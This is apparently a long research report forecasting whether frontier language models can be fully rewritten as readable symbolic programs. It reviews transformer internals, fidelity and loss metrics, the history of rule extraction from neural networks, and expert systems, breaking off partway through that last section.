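# Can large AI models be fully rewritten as symbolic programs? A forecast

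## What would a full symbolic transcription be, and what would count as success?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that no person chose. Engineers write a short piece of code that sets the order of the arithmetic. A training procedure then adjusts these numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the training data. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while everything it learns about them is stored in millions of weights.

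Symbolic transcription means replacing a network's learned components with human-readable rules, programs, equations or sentences that can run in the components' place. Researchers have done this for small networks and for pieces of larger ones. It is still unclear whether anyone can do it for a whole frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, and keep doing it as the models grow.

### How a transformer computes

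Most large language models are transformers. A transformer takes a text and gives a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. It begins by looking up a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each token in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to every vector. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts a layer in one line, leaving out some details of position and scaling:

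$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $f_i^l$ is what its MLP block adds. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix (*Failure by Interference*, 2025). This gives a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

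Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes what proportion to take from that token and from each earlier one, then adds a transformed mixture of their vectors to the token's running sum. An MLP block works on each token's vector separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the running sum is the only channel between components, so anything that takes in the same vectors and adds a vector of the right size can replace a head or a block.

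We also have some reason to hope for readable stand-ins, because directions in these vectors often have a recognisable meaning. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the best-known case, a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when an image, or a text in any of several languages, refers to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers forced its activation far above the normal range, the model described itself as the bridge.

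### Swapping one part for a program

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) describes an attempt to replace attention heads with Python programs. The proportions that a head computes form a table, with one row for each token and one column for each token it might draw on. The researchers recorded these tables on simple children's stories. They gave a language model a summary of the largest entries and asked it for a Python function that would produce the same table from the text alone. They scored each function by its overlap with the real tables, had the language model revise it once, and then ran the original network with the function's table in place of the head's own. Many of the programs do little more than point every token at the first one. The library of 1,664 programs for four models cost about $150. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity,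 a measure of prediction error defined below, by as little as 16% on average.

Replacing a quarter of the heads replaces much less than a quarter of the model. The programs supply only the attention proportions, so the matrices that transform the vectors and all the MLP blocks stay unchanged. In GPT-2 small, one of the four models, about 14 million of the 124 million weights produce those proportions, so even a perfect program for every head would leave nearly nine-tenths of the model unchanged. The share replaced is therefore better counted in weights than in heads.

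A transcription is full when no learned component keeps its original numerical form, and partial otherwise. Describing a component does not transcribe it. "This head tracks the subject of the verb" may be true, but nobody can run the model with that sentence in place of the head. A second language model could read the sentence and predict the head's output, but that model is itself a learned network, so a full transcription would have to transcribe it too.

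### Right, faithful and readable

Suppose a small network adds two whole numbers between 0 and 99. It gets 9,200 of the 10,000 possible sums right and drops a carry in the other 800. The line `return a + b` could replace it. That line is easy to read and always correct, but it matches the network on only 92% of sums. A longer program could add the numbers and then apply a short rule for when the carry goes missing, which would reproduce the network's 800 errors too. A table of the network's 10,000 answers would also match it on every sum, but would not explain any of them.

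Accuracy is how often the replacement is right, fidelity is how closely it reproduces the original's behaviour, and comprehensibility is how easily a person can read and reason with it. The older literature on extracting rules from networks used similar criteria. An inspector would want the program with the carry rule, since the purpose of an inspection is to find the network's mistakes.

High agreement can make a copy seem more faithful to the original than it is. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), a study of training one network to imitate another, shows that two unrelated networks that are right 75% and 95% of the time must agree on at least 70% of cases, because both are usually right. As a control, the researchers trained a second imitator in the same way on an unrelated teacher network and measured how closely it agreed with the first teacher. If it agrees about as closely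 as the first teacher's own imitator does, the agreement comes from general accuracy rather than imitation. Perfect agreement looks out of reach even when the imitator is itself a network. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports agreement below 100% throughout, in experiments that focused on imitators with the same design as their teachers. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between how well an imitator performed and how closely it matched its teacher. It would therefore be unreasonable to require a program to match the original model exactly.

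### How researchers score a replacement

The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a long text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.0 is a perplexity of about 7.4, which is roughly as uncertain as choosing among seven equally likely tokens. A 16% rise in perplexity adds about 0.15 to the loss. Both measures compare the model with real text, so they are closer to accuracy than to fidelity, and two models with the same loss can make different mistakes.

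Two other measures compare the replacement with the original directly. Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both have the same most likely token. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses all the probabilities. If the original gives token $x$ probability $p(x)$ and the replacement gives it $q(x)$, the divergence is

$$\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

which is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

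Any such number needs a baseline, and the common one is zero ablation, which sets the component's output to zero. For attention heads, this baseline is hard to beat. In TinyLlama-1.1B, Hayes and colleagues found that zeroing heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs, up to about a quarter of the heads. They suspect that the heads easiest to imitate were contributing almost nothing.

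In other cases, the same baseline makes a replacement look much better than it is. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the running vector at one layer of GPT-4 with a reconstruction built from a dictionary of 16 million sparse features (learned directions, few of them active at once). The reconstruction avoided 98.2% of the increase in loss that zeroing the vector would have caused. That score can mean little, because zeroing the whole vector damages the model so badly that almost any replacement does better. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original loss is 2.0, and that it rises to 12.0 with the vector zeroed but only to 2.18 with the reconstruction. The score is then (12.0 − 2.18)/(12.0 − 2.0), or 98.2%, even though the reconstruction has raised the model's loss by 9%.

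Gao and colleagues preferred to measure pretraining compute recovered, which is the share of the original model's training compute needed to reach the replacement's loss. Their replacement recovered 10%. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a gap that looks tiny in loss is enormous in compute. Of the common measures, this one is the hardest to inflate.

### The transcription anyone could write today

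An easy way to turn any network into symbols is to print each neuron as a line of code, such as `n17 = max(0, 0.23*n1 - 1.07*n2 + ...)`. The resulting program reproduces the network almost exactly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the record of such a computation on one input the "straightforward explanation", and notes that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) grants that it is a valid explanation, causal and falsifiable. It is still a bad explanation because it compresses nothing and treats every input separately.

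The obvious objection is length, since a model with 100 billion weights, printed one to a line, would be thousands of times as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. But limiting length would not ensure readability, because a compressed archive of the weights is shorter and even less readable. A short explanation can also be too vague to be useful. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, observe that calling a component "a mathematical function" is valid but trivial. They would look for the least complex explanation that still lets a reader reconstruct what each component does, within a set tolerance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) cautions that a short list of the weights used on a given input is only a proxy for a short account of the computation.

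The main requirement is therefore that each part be readable, with a stated meaning that lets a reader predict its output on new inputs. The printed neuron fails because nobody can say what `n1` stands for. An equation with fitted constants passes if the reader knows what the constants do.

### Where the ambition comes from

Much of the ambition traces back to Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes Olah's hope as a kind of reverse compilation. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions, and Olah wanted to go the other way, from a trained network to code that people could understand. The code might be as large as the whole Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the model, where most interpretability work settled for approximations in particular cases. (Hubinger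 warned that the post was an interpretation of Olah's beliefs.)

Olah's 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* explains why one would want code at all. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size, so testing cannot cover them all, but a program is a finite description of what happens on every one. In a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah was more guarded about the form of that description, saying that reverse-engineering an interesting network was probably harder than reverse-engineering the kernel and that the result need not look like Python. "The weights are the code", Olah said, once someone has worked out what they connect. An image network's car detector detects windows above and wheels below, and Olah saw no simpler way to describe it. Such a rule passes the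 readability test above, even with its numbers left in.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, wanted the code for a different purpose. In their scheme, a neural network discovers how to do a task, and a second AI extracts the algorithm and rewrites it as ordinary software. The software carries a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification written by people, and secure hardware runs only software that has such a proof. They argue that networks are good at learning because training can improve the weights in small steps, while a search through all possible programs can't be guided this way. Once learning is over, they say, the network has no special advantage, so replacing it should not reduce performance. Other software can carry out the same computation, but that software could just be the network's weights written out as code, so it doesn't follow that a readable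 or provable version exists.

The two plans also have different criteria for success. Tegmark and Omohundro would run the program and retire the network, so a program that does the job safely is good enough even if it lacks the network's quirks. Someone who wants to audit a network that stays in service needs a program that is faithful to it, above all where the network misbehaves.

Only a full transcription can support the claim that a model will never do something. Partial work can show that a certain head copies names, or help an engineer repair a known fault. Olah hoped for statements like "in no situation will the model deliberately do X", but a single untranscribed block could hide an exception. Imperfect fidelity also undermines such statements. If a transcription matches the network on 99% of tokens, a proof about the transcription doesn't establish what the network does on the other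 1%, unless people run the transcription in place of the network.

Critics doubt that any reader could use such a document. One reply to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao's late-2025 defence of the full ambition, argued that answering even one question with certainty means ruling out hidden structure everywhere in the model, which is more than a human mind can hold. This seems right for a person reading alone, but less clearly so for code that tools can search. Engineers make reliable claims about the Linux kernel, which no one holds in mind either, by checking every place that calls a function. This works only if the parts do what their labels describe and nothing else. Gao concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability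 team has stopped aiming at complete reverse-engineering.

### A question that a forecast can answer

This report forecasts whether anyone will publish a full symbolic transcription of a frontier language model by the end of 2030 or, failing that, by the end of 2036. The terms below are strict enough for an outsider to check. The weaker version in the right-hand column would still be a large advance.

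| | Full transcription | Substantial partial transcription |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Among the ten most capable language models at its release, which came no more than two years before the transcription | The same |
| Share replaced | Every learned component, including the table of token vectors | At least half of the weights, some of them in MLP blocks |
| Loss allowed | At least 50% of pretraining compute recovered, and 95% top-1 agreement on text and tasks not used in making it | The same |
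| Reader | A software engineer with ordinary tools | An engineer, or an AI system whose claims an engineer can check |

The thresholds involve some judgement. Recovering half the training compute is a lenient requirement by commercial standards, but it is five times what Gao and colleagues recovered after altering a single layer of GPT-4. The 95% agreement threshold allows for the shortfall seen even in networks trained to imitate another, and it should be clearly higher than the agreement between the original and a separately trained network with the same loss. The two-year limit is there because transcribing a long-retired model would not show that the method can keep pace with new ones. A program can pass however slowly it runs.

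To test the reader, an examiner would pick a few hundred parts at random. Using only the documentation, the reader would have to predict correctly, nine times in ten, what each part does on new inputs and what would change if someone edited it. The result could depend on whether the reader is a human or an AI. According to Hubinger, Olah expected networks to become more readable as they approached human ability and then less readable as their concepts became alien. Hubinger thought the later decline might be an artefact of using a human overseer, and that a reader with enough AI help might never encounter it.

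## What did rule extraction from neural networks achieve, and where did it stop?

Rule extraction means deriving if-then rules, decision trees or automata from a trained neural network. Researchers have done it since 1988, longer than any other kind of symbolic transcription. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, counted 89 papers and 81 distinct methods for networks whose signals pass once from input to output. Many of the papers date from the 1990s, and fewer appeared afterward until a recent rise.

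Gallant built the first system, which Baron (1994) describes in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*. It used a neural network for medical diagnosis in which all but a few of the units stood for symptoms, diseases and treatments. To explain a conclusion, a program listed the inputs that favoured it, largest weight first, until together they outweighed everything not yet listed. Those inputs became the conditions of a rule. Doctors judged the rules reasonable. Most of the units had names before training began, an advantage that later researchers mostly lacked.

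### How the field sorted and judged its methods

The classification that researchers still use comes from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. It turns mainly on how far a method looks inside the network:

- A decompositional method writes rules for every output unit and every hidden unit (a unit between input and output), then combines them.
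- A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and learns rules from its answers.
- An eclectic method uses some internal information, such as which weights are large, but writes rules that lead directly from inputs to outputs.

The survey also compared methods by the form of their rules, whether they needed a specially trained network, and how fast their running time grew. Dancey (2008), in *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, lists the survey's four criteria for the rules themselves: accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Rules are consistent if those taken from a retrained network classify cases in the same way. In practice, researchers measured comprehensibility by counting rules and conditions, which is a weaker test than checking whether each part has a stated meaning.

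### Reading rules from a single unit

The standard decompositional approach of the early 1990s was subset search. Take an invented unit with five inputs, a to e, each either 0 or 1. Their weights are 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 and 0.1, and the unit switches on when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold of 5.0. A program goes through the combinations of inputs, smallest first, and keeps each one that is enough to switch the unit on whatever the other inputs do. No pair is enough, because the best pair gives only 4.1. Any three of a, b, c and d give at least 5.9. Of the 32 combinations, 10 succeed. The program discards those that contain a smaller successful combination, which leaves four rules:

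- if a, b and c, then on
- if a, b and d, then on
- if a, c and d, then on
- if b, c and d, then on

The number of combinations doubles with every added input. Twenty inputs give about a million, and the 228 inputs of one network described below give more than 10^68. Programs therefore capped the length or number of the rules, which reduced fidelity. The method also assumes that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off.

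Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed that such lists often hide a simpler pattern. The four rules above amount to "at least 3 of a, b, c and d". Their M-of-N method finds this kind of rule without trying every combination:

1. Group the links into a unit that have similar weights.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
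3. Remove groups that cannot affect the result, or that never do so on the training examples.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the thresholds.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count with its threshold.
6. Simplify the rule where possible.

In the example, a to d form a group with an average weight of 2.0, and e drops out. The unit is then on when 2.0 times the number of true inputs exceeds 5.0, so at least three of the four must be true. The method's running time grows roughly as the cube of the number of links, while that of subset search grows exponentially.

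Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on networks built from rules. Their system, KBANN, turns a set of textbook rules into a network, with one unit for each conclusion and large weights on the links from its conditions. It also adds low-weight links to other inputs so that training can correct the rules. One task was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The 14 starting rules recognised none of the 53 promoters in the data. After training, the network had 228 input units and about 3,000 links. The M-of-N method reduced it to fewer than 14 rules, which agreed with the network on 99% of training examples and were about as accurate as the network on new ones. Subset search produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, which agreed with the network on only 87% of training examples.

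No other result from the period comes as close to a full transcription, but the network was unusually easy to read. The starting rules named its units, and Towell and Shavlik had to assume that training left the units' meanings roughly intact. Ordinary training also doesn't sort weights into neat groups. To extend the M-of-N method beyond networks built from rules, Craven and Shavlik's *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks* used soft weight-sharing, a training procedure that encourages weights to cluster.

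### Growing a tree from the network's answers

A program that ignores the hidden units does not need them to have meanings. Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated extraction as a learning problem. A trained network will label any input, so a program can generate as many examples as it needs. Their best-known method, TREPAN, uses this to grow a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, give the steps:

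1. Label the training examples with the network's answers, and put them all in one node.
2. Choose the node where a new test could most improve fidelity. The score of node $n$ is $f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$, where reach is the share of inputs that arrive there. A node that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. That puts it ahead of a node that receives 5% and matches on half, which scores 0.025.
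3. Generate new inputs that satisfy every test on the path to that node, and have the network label them, until there are at least 1,000 examples.
4. Find the single test that best separates the classes, then try to extend it into an M-of-N test.
5. Turn a node into a leaf once it almost certainly contains only one class. Stop when the tree has 15 tests.

An ordinary tree-learning program has fewer examples to work with as it moves down the tree. TREPAN avoids this by generating more examples. The table compares TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data. The networks had either no hidden units or one hidden layer of at most 40 units.

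| Task | Inputs | Examples | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 303 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Congressional voting | 15 | 435 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 |
| Promoters | 57 | 468 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 20,000 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 |

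TREPAN's trees were small and beat C4.5's on all four tasks, though the difference on the promoter task was not statistically significant. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree used 10 tests and did slightly better than C4.5's, which used 155.

The share of the network's mistakes that the trees copied can be calculated from the same figures. On promoters the network was wrong on 9.4% of cases and the tree on 12.4%, and they disagreed on 14.3%. With only two classes, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so both were wrong on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3)/2, or about 3.8%, of cases. This means the tree reproduced only about 40% of the network's errors. The same calculation gives 58% for protein-coding DNA, 83% for voting and 90% for heart disease. Some of these percentages are based on only a few dozen errors, but the trees reproduced a clearly smaller share of errors on the two tasks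 with around 60 inputs than on the two with around 14.

Step 3 also has a problem when applied to language. TREPAN draws each input value separately, according to how common it is in the training data. That is tolerable for a table of patient data, but drawing each word of a text separately produces gibberish, and a tree fitted to a model's outputs on gibberish might poorly describe its behaviour on real text. A modern extractor could have a language model write the queries instead.

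### Copying a network or improving on it

When a network makes a mistake, an extracted rule can't be both faithful and right. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Let $h(x)$ be the correct answer for input $x$, $f_N(x)$ the network's answer and $f_R(x)$ the rules' answer. Then

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)], \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq h(x)]$$

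Rules with perfect fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy, so any improvement on the network counts against them.

Zhou answered that researchers had been confusing two goals, replacing a network and understanding it. A readable replacement doesn't need fidelity to the network, while someone studying the network can ignore how accurate the extracted rules are. Rules that are more accurate than the network are even a bad sign for the person studying it, because they cannot be describing what it does.

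By this standard, much of the field's success was in building classifiers. Towell and Shavlik also tested their methods on splice junctions, the points where cells cut surplus segments out of a gene's RNA, and found that the M-of-N rules were slightly more accurate on new examples than the network itself. On training examples that the network got wrong, the rules gave the network's answer only 31% of the time for splice junctions and 10% for promoters. There were few such examples, so the second figure in particular is uncertain. Rules like these would suit Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, but an auditor who relied on them would miss most of the network's errors.

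### Rules with a proof

A pedagogical tree or M-of-N list may match a network 95% of the time, but neither guarantees that its rules always hold. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* presents a way to prove individual rules, called validity interval analysis, which gives each unit a range of possible activations. To test the rule "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the answer is *safe*", a program assumes that the inputs lie in those ranges but the answer is *unsafe*. It then works forwards and backwards through the layers, using linear programming to narrow each unit's range to values consistent with its neighbours. If the ranges become contradictory, no such input exists, so the rule always holds.

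Thrun applied this to a network that predicted the position of a robot arm, to separate safe joint angles from those that would drive the arm into the table. The program started from a random position and widened the ranges for as long as the proof still worked. Some rules were broad. One, which covered 17.1% of all positions, classified the arm as safe whenever the second joint's angle was at most 90.5° and the third's at most 27.3°. Coverage then grew more slowly as rules were added. Ten rules covered 30.2% of positions on average, 100 covered 47.8%, 1,000 covered 61.6% and 10,000 covered 84.4%.

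This network had four input, five hidden and four output units, with 49 weights and thresholds if its layers were fully connected. Even so, 10,000 rules were not enough to describe its behavior. Each rule describes a box, but the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, and it takes a great many boxes to fill the space beside a curve. A less cautious prover would have needed fewer rules, since Thrun's handled each layer separately and could miss rules that were true. Thrun nevertheless wrote that neural networks "are their own best description" and doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for arbitrary networks.

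### Automata from recurrent networks

Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a vector of activations, the state, from each step to the next. A finite automaton also moves from state to state as it reads, but it has a short, fixed list of states. Baron describes experiments from the early 1990s in which researchers trained recurrent networks to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s and then extracted an automaton from each. In one task, the network had to accept only strings that never contain three zeros in a row. An automaton for this task needs four states: the last symbol was not a zero, one zero has just appeared, two zeros have just appeared, or three in a row have already appeared.

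The usual procedure divides each unit's activation range into a few bands and treats each combination of bands as a possible state. A program feeds symbols to the network, records which state follows which, and merges states that lead to the same results. Each state is a pattern of activity across the units, so the method doesn't need to assign a meaning to any individual unit. Zhou notes that a later version of the Andrews taxonomy put these methods in their own category, "compositional", largely for this reason.

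The method worked because the networks and the languages were tiny. Three units with two bands each allow 8 combinations. The vectors in GPT-2 small have 768 numbers, which at two bands each would allow 2^768 combinations. A program need only record the combinations that occur, but nearly every new text would produce new ones. Since 2024, researchers have extracted full programs as well as automata from small recurrent networks and transformers.

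### Attempts on deep networks

Most of the methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers. DeepRED, an attempt to handle deeper networks, fits decision trees that predict each unit's activation from the layer below, then merges the resulting rules across layers by substitution until they depend only on the inputs.

Substitution can make the rule set unmanageably large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an output rule has three conditions, each about a hidden unit, and that any of four rules about the layer below can satisfy each condition. Merging one layer turns the output rule into 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, rules. If each of those has nine conditions, merging another layer in the same way gives 64 × 4^9, or nearly 17 million. Many would be redundant or contradictory, and DeepRED prunes unimportant inputs to limit the growth. Its successor,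 REM-D, merges rules as soon as it produces them. According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, both methods' running times still grew exponentially with depth, a problem that a later method, ECLAIRE, was designed to solve.

Merging would be unnecessary if people could understand the hidden units. A program with many layers of functions is readable when each function has a clear job, and substituting them all into one large expression would not improve it. But networks usually spread each concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts. El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest that the right intermediate terms may therefore be patterns across groups of units. They conclude that black-box methods suit deep networks best, but warn that these methods only approximate what a network does.

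In *Fidex and FidexGlo*, Bologna, Boutay and colleagues (2025) applied the black-box approach to convolutional networks, the standard design for images. They added a layer that rounds each pixel's brightness to one of a fixed set of levels, so that every possible boundary between classes lies at a known value. For each training image, their program builds a rule from conditions such as "this pixel is darker than that level", adding at each step the condition that most improves agreement with the network. It then selects rules, starting with those that cover the most images, until every training image has one.

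On handwritten digits, this produced about 6,080 rules for a small network, with 96.4% fidelity on new images. A much deeper network, which sorted photographs of faces into happy and unhappy, required 6,765 rules to reach 93.1% fidelity. Some individual rules make sense when drawn on a picture. Several rules for happy faces pick out bright teeth and the corners of the mouth. But the training set contained only 28,709 faces, so there was about one rule for every four faces. The rules were right on 86.2% of new faces and the network on 90.8%, while always answering "unhappy" would have been right on 75%.

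The rules also cannot fully replace the network. If an image matches rules for two different classes, the procedure keeps the rules that agree with the network's answer, so someone still has to run the network. Choosing rules this way probably inflates the fidelity figures too.

### What changed as the tasks grew

Researchers measured fidelity in different ways, so the figures below are not strictly comparable. The pattern in the number of rules is clear enough without comparing fidelity.

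| Study | Network | Task and inputs | Rules or tests | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towell and Shavlik, M-of-N | About 3,000 links, built from rules | Promoters, 57 DNA letters | Fewer than 14 | 99%, on training examples |
| Towell and Shavlik, subset | The same | The same | 322 | 87%, on training examples |
| Thrun | 5 hidden units | Robot arm, 4 numbers | 10,000 | Exact, but covering 84.4% of inputs |
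| Craven and Shavlik | At most 40 hidden units | Heart disease, 13 features | 12 | 94.1% |
| Craven and Shavlik | At most 40 hidden units | Protein-coding DNA, 64 features | 10 | 92.4% |
| Bologna and colleagues | 25 small networks that vote | Breast cancer, 9 features | 14 | 99.4% |
| Bologna and colleagues | Small convolutional network | Digits, 784 pixels | 6,082 | 96.4% |
| Bologna and colleagues | 16-layer network with two layers added | Digits, 784 pixels | 6,064 | 96.4% |
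| Bologna and colleagues | 16-layer network with two layers added | Faces, 2,304 pixels | 6,765 | 93.1% |
| Bologna and colleagues | 16-layer network with two layers added | Cracks in buildings, 4,096 pixels | 1,104 | 99.3% |

Rule extraction worked on small tables of data. When a table had a dozen or so named columns and two or three possible answers, researchers could usually get a dozen rules that matched the network on well over 90% of cases. On larger tasks, the methods stopped producing rules that people could use. With images, for example, researchers could still get high agreement, but only from thousands of rules about single pixels, too many for anyone to read through.

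The number of rules depended less on the size of the network than one might expect. On digits, the small network and the much deeper one needed almost the same number of rules, presumably because they behaved almost identically. The crack detector took in the largest images but needed the fewest rules of the image tasks, since finding a dark patch on a bright wall is simple. The length of a black-box description seems to depend on how complicated the behaviour is and how well the available terms suit it. This suggests that a language model would be hard to describe from the outside. Its behaviour includes grammar, arithmetic and a large store of facts, and it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, while these networks chose among ten classes at most.

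Running time would be another obstacle. One of the extractions by Bologna and colleagues took about 13 hours on 128 processors, and the time grows with the number of possible conditions and with the square of the number of training examples. Their 64-by-64 images allowed about a million conditions. A text of 1,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, allows 50 million of the form "this token in this position". Going from 60,000 images to a billion passages of text would multiply the running time by a further factor of about 280 million.

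### Did the field simply lack people?

Rule extraction may have stalled for lack of effort. Researchers produced 81 methods in 35 years, a small number by the standards of modern machine learning, and few of those researchers tried deep networks. In *Rule Extraction* (1999), Craven and Shavlik complained that nearly a decade of active research had had less impact than it should have, though they thought that attention to some neglected issues could still change this. El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest that the later decline may reflect a general loss of interest in neural networks. Demand was probably weak too. On three of TREPAN's four tasks, the extracted tree was only one to three percentage points more accurate than a tree learned directly from the data, so most users had little reason to train a network first.

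Interest in rule extraction was never negligible, and the 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues has 966 citing works. More importantly, extraction needed very little human labour. Once written, the program ran unattended, limited by the number of combinations it had to search or the number of rules it produced. More people could have found better shortcuts, but in many cases the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every instance quickly. When interest and far more computing power arrived in the 2010s and 2020s, researchers extracted longer lists of rules from deeper networks.

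More research might have substantially improved the vocabulary of the rules. Nearly all these methods produced rules about raw inputs or single hidden units, which are poor terms for describing a large network. Sparse features, the learned directions that often have a recognisable meaning, are an attempt to supply better terms, and the extraction programs of the 1990s had nothing like them. The record is therefore strong evidence that nobody will transcribe a frontier model into rules about individual tokens and neurons, but much weaker evidence about transcriptions that use newer terms such as sparse features.

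## What does the record of hand-built expert systems predict?

An expert system is a program that works in one narrow field, using knowledge that people wrote down for it, usually as if-then rules. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s, and by the 1980s some large companies relied on them. Doctors and engineers already had words for the things that mattered in their work, so the builders didn't have to discover the right terms inside a network, as people extracting rules from networks mostly did. The record of expert systems therefore gives some idea of how much work a large set of readable rules takes when good terms are available from the start.

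### What a rule looked like

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, printed one of its rules. In plainer words, it applies if:

1. the sample came from the patient's blood,
2. the bacteria are Gram-negative (they do not hold a standard purple stain),
3. the bacteria are rod-shaped, and
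4. the patient's defences against infection are weakened.

The conclusion is that the organism may be *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, with a strength of 0.6 out of 1.

MYCIN worked backwards from possible conclusions. To find out whether the organism was *Pseudomonas*, it searched for rules that ended in that conclusion and checked their conditions. If the data did not settle a condition, it searched for other rules that could, or asked the doctor. When two rules with strengths $x$ and $y$ supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them into $x + y(1 - x)$, so two rules of strength 0.6 gave 0.84. A doctor could type "why" after a question to see the rule MYCIN was trying to apply. In a preliminary evaluation outside the clinic, a majority of an expert panel judged MYCIN's decisions to be the same as their own or just as good in 90% of cases.

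Knowledge engineers, the programmers who wrote such rules, interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules, ran them on test cases and went back to the specialist with the mistakes. Feigenbaum describes the work on PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. The engineers took MYCIN, removed its rules about infections, and used the rest to run new ones. They went through 100 cases with a lung specialist and arrived at 55 rules, none of which appeared in any medical textbook. Gaps and contradictions in the rules so far sometimes surprised the specialist and sometimes frustrated him. The work took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the specialist between about 90% and 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match counted as agreement.

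### The knowledge-engineering bottleneck

Feigenbaum's group at Stanford started in 1965 with DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. By 1977 Feigenbaum was calling acquiring expert knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building useful systems. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by members of the group, traces the observation to their 1970 report on DENDRAL. In the earliest version, even the atomic weight of carbon was written into the code, so adding an element meant editing the program. Moving such facts into separate tables made them easy to change, but someone still had to find out what knowledge the program needed.

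People have since used "bottleneck" for several difficulties, not all of which apply to transcription. The first was that experts could not say what they knew. Feigenbaum wrote that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", and that a second person could uncover this knowledge only through painstaking work on many specific problems. Experts found it easier to spot a wrong answer than to state the rule it broke. Their vocabulary was also a problem. *Knowledge Engineering* warns that the words an expert uses with a novice are probably too coarse for a program that has to perform well, so part of the engineer's job was to help the expert find better ones.

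Keeping the rules consistent was a separate problem. The MYCIN team had assumed that an expert could add a rule without looking at the others. But some experts needed to see similar rules first, largely to decide how strong the new one should be. They also sometimes needed to know how the program would use the rule. One reason is that the formula for combining strengths can count the same evidence twice. If two rules of strength 0.6 rest on the same evidence, the program arrives at 0.84 instead of 0.6, even though each rule is reasonable alone.

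The team's remedy was a loop in which the expert proposed a change, the engineer made it and reran old cases to see what it had broken, and the two discussed any damage before trying new cases. *Knowledge Engineering* calls the slowness of this loop one of the key problems in building an expert system. EMYCIN, the version of MYCIN without medical rules, helped a little by comparing each new rule with the existing ones on the same subject. It reported a contradiction if two rules had the same conditions but conflicting conclusions, and an overlap if one rule would apply whenever another did.

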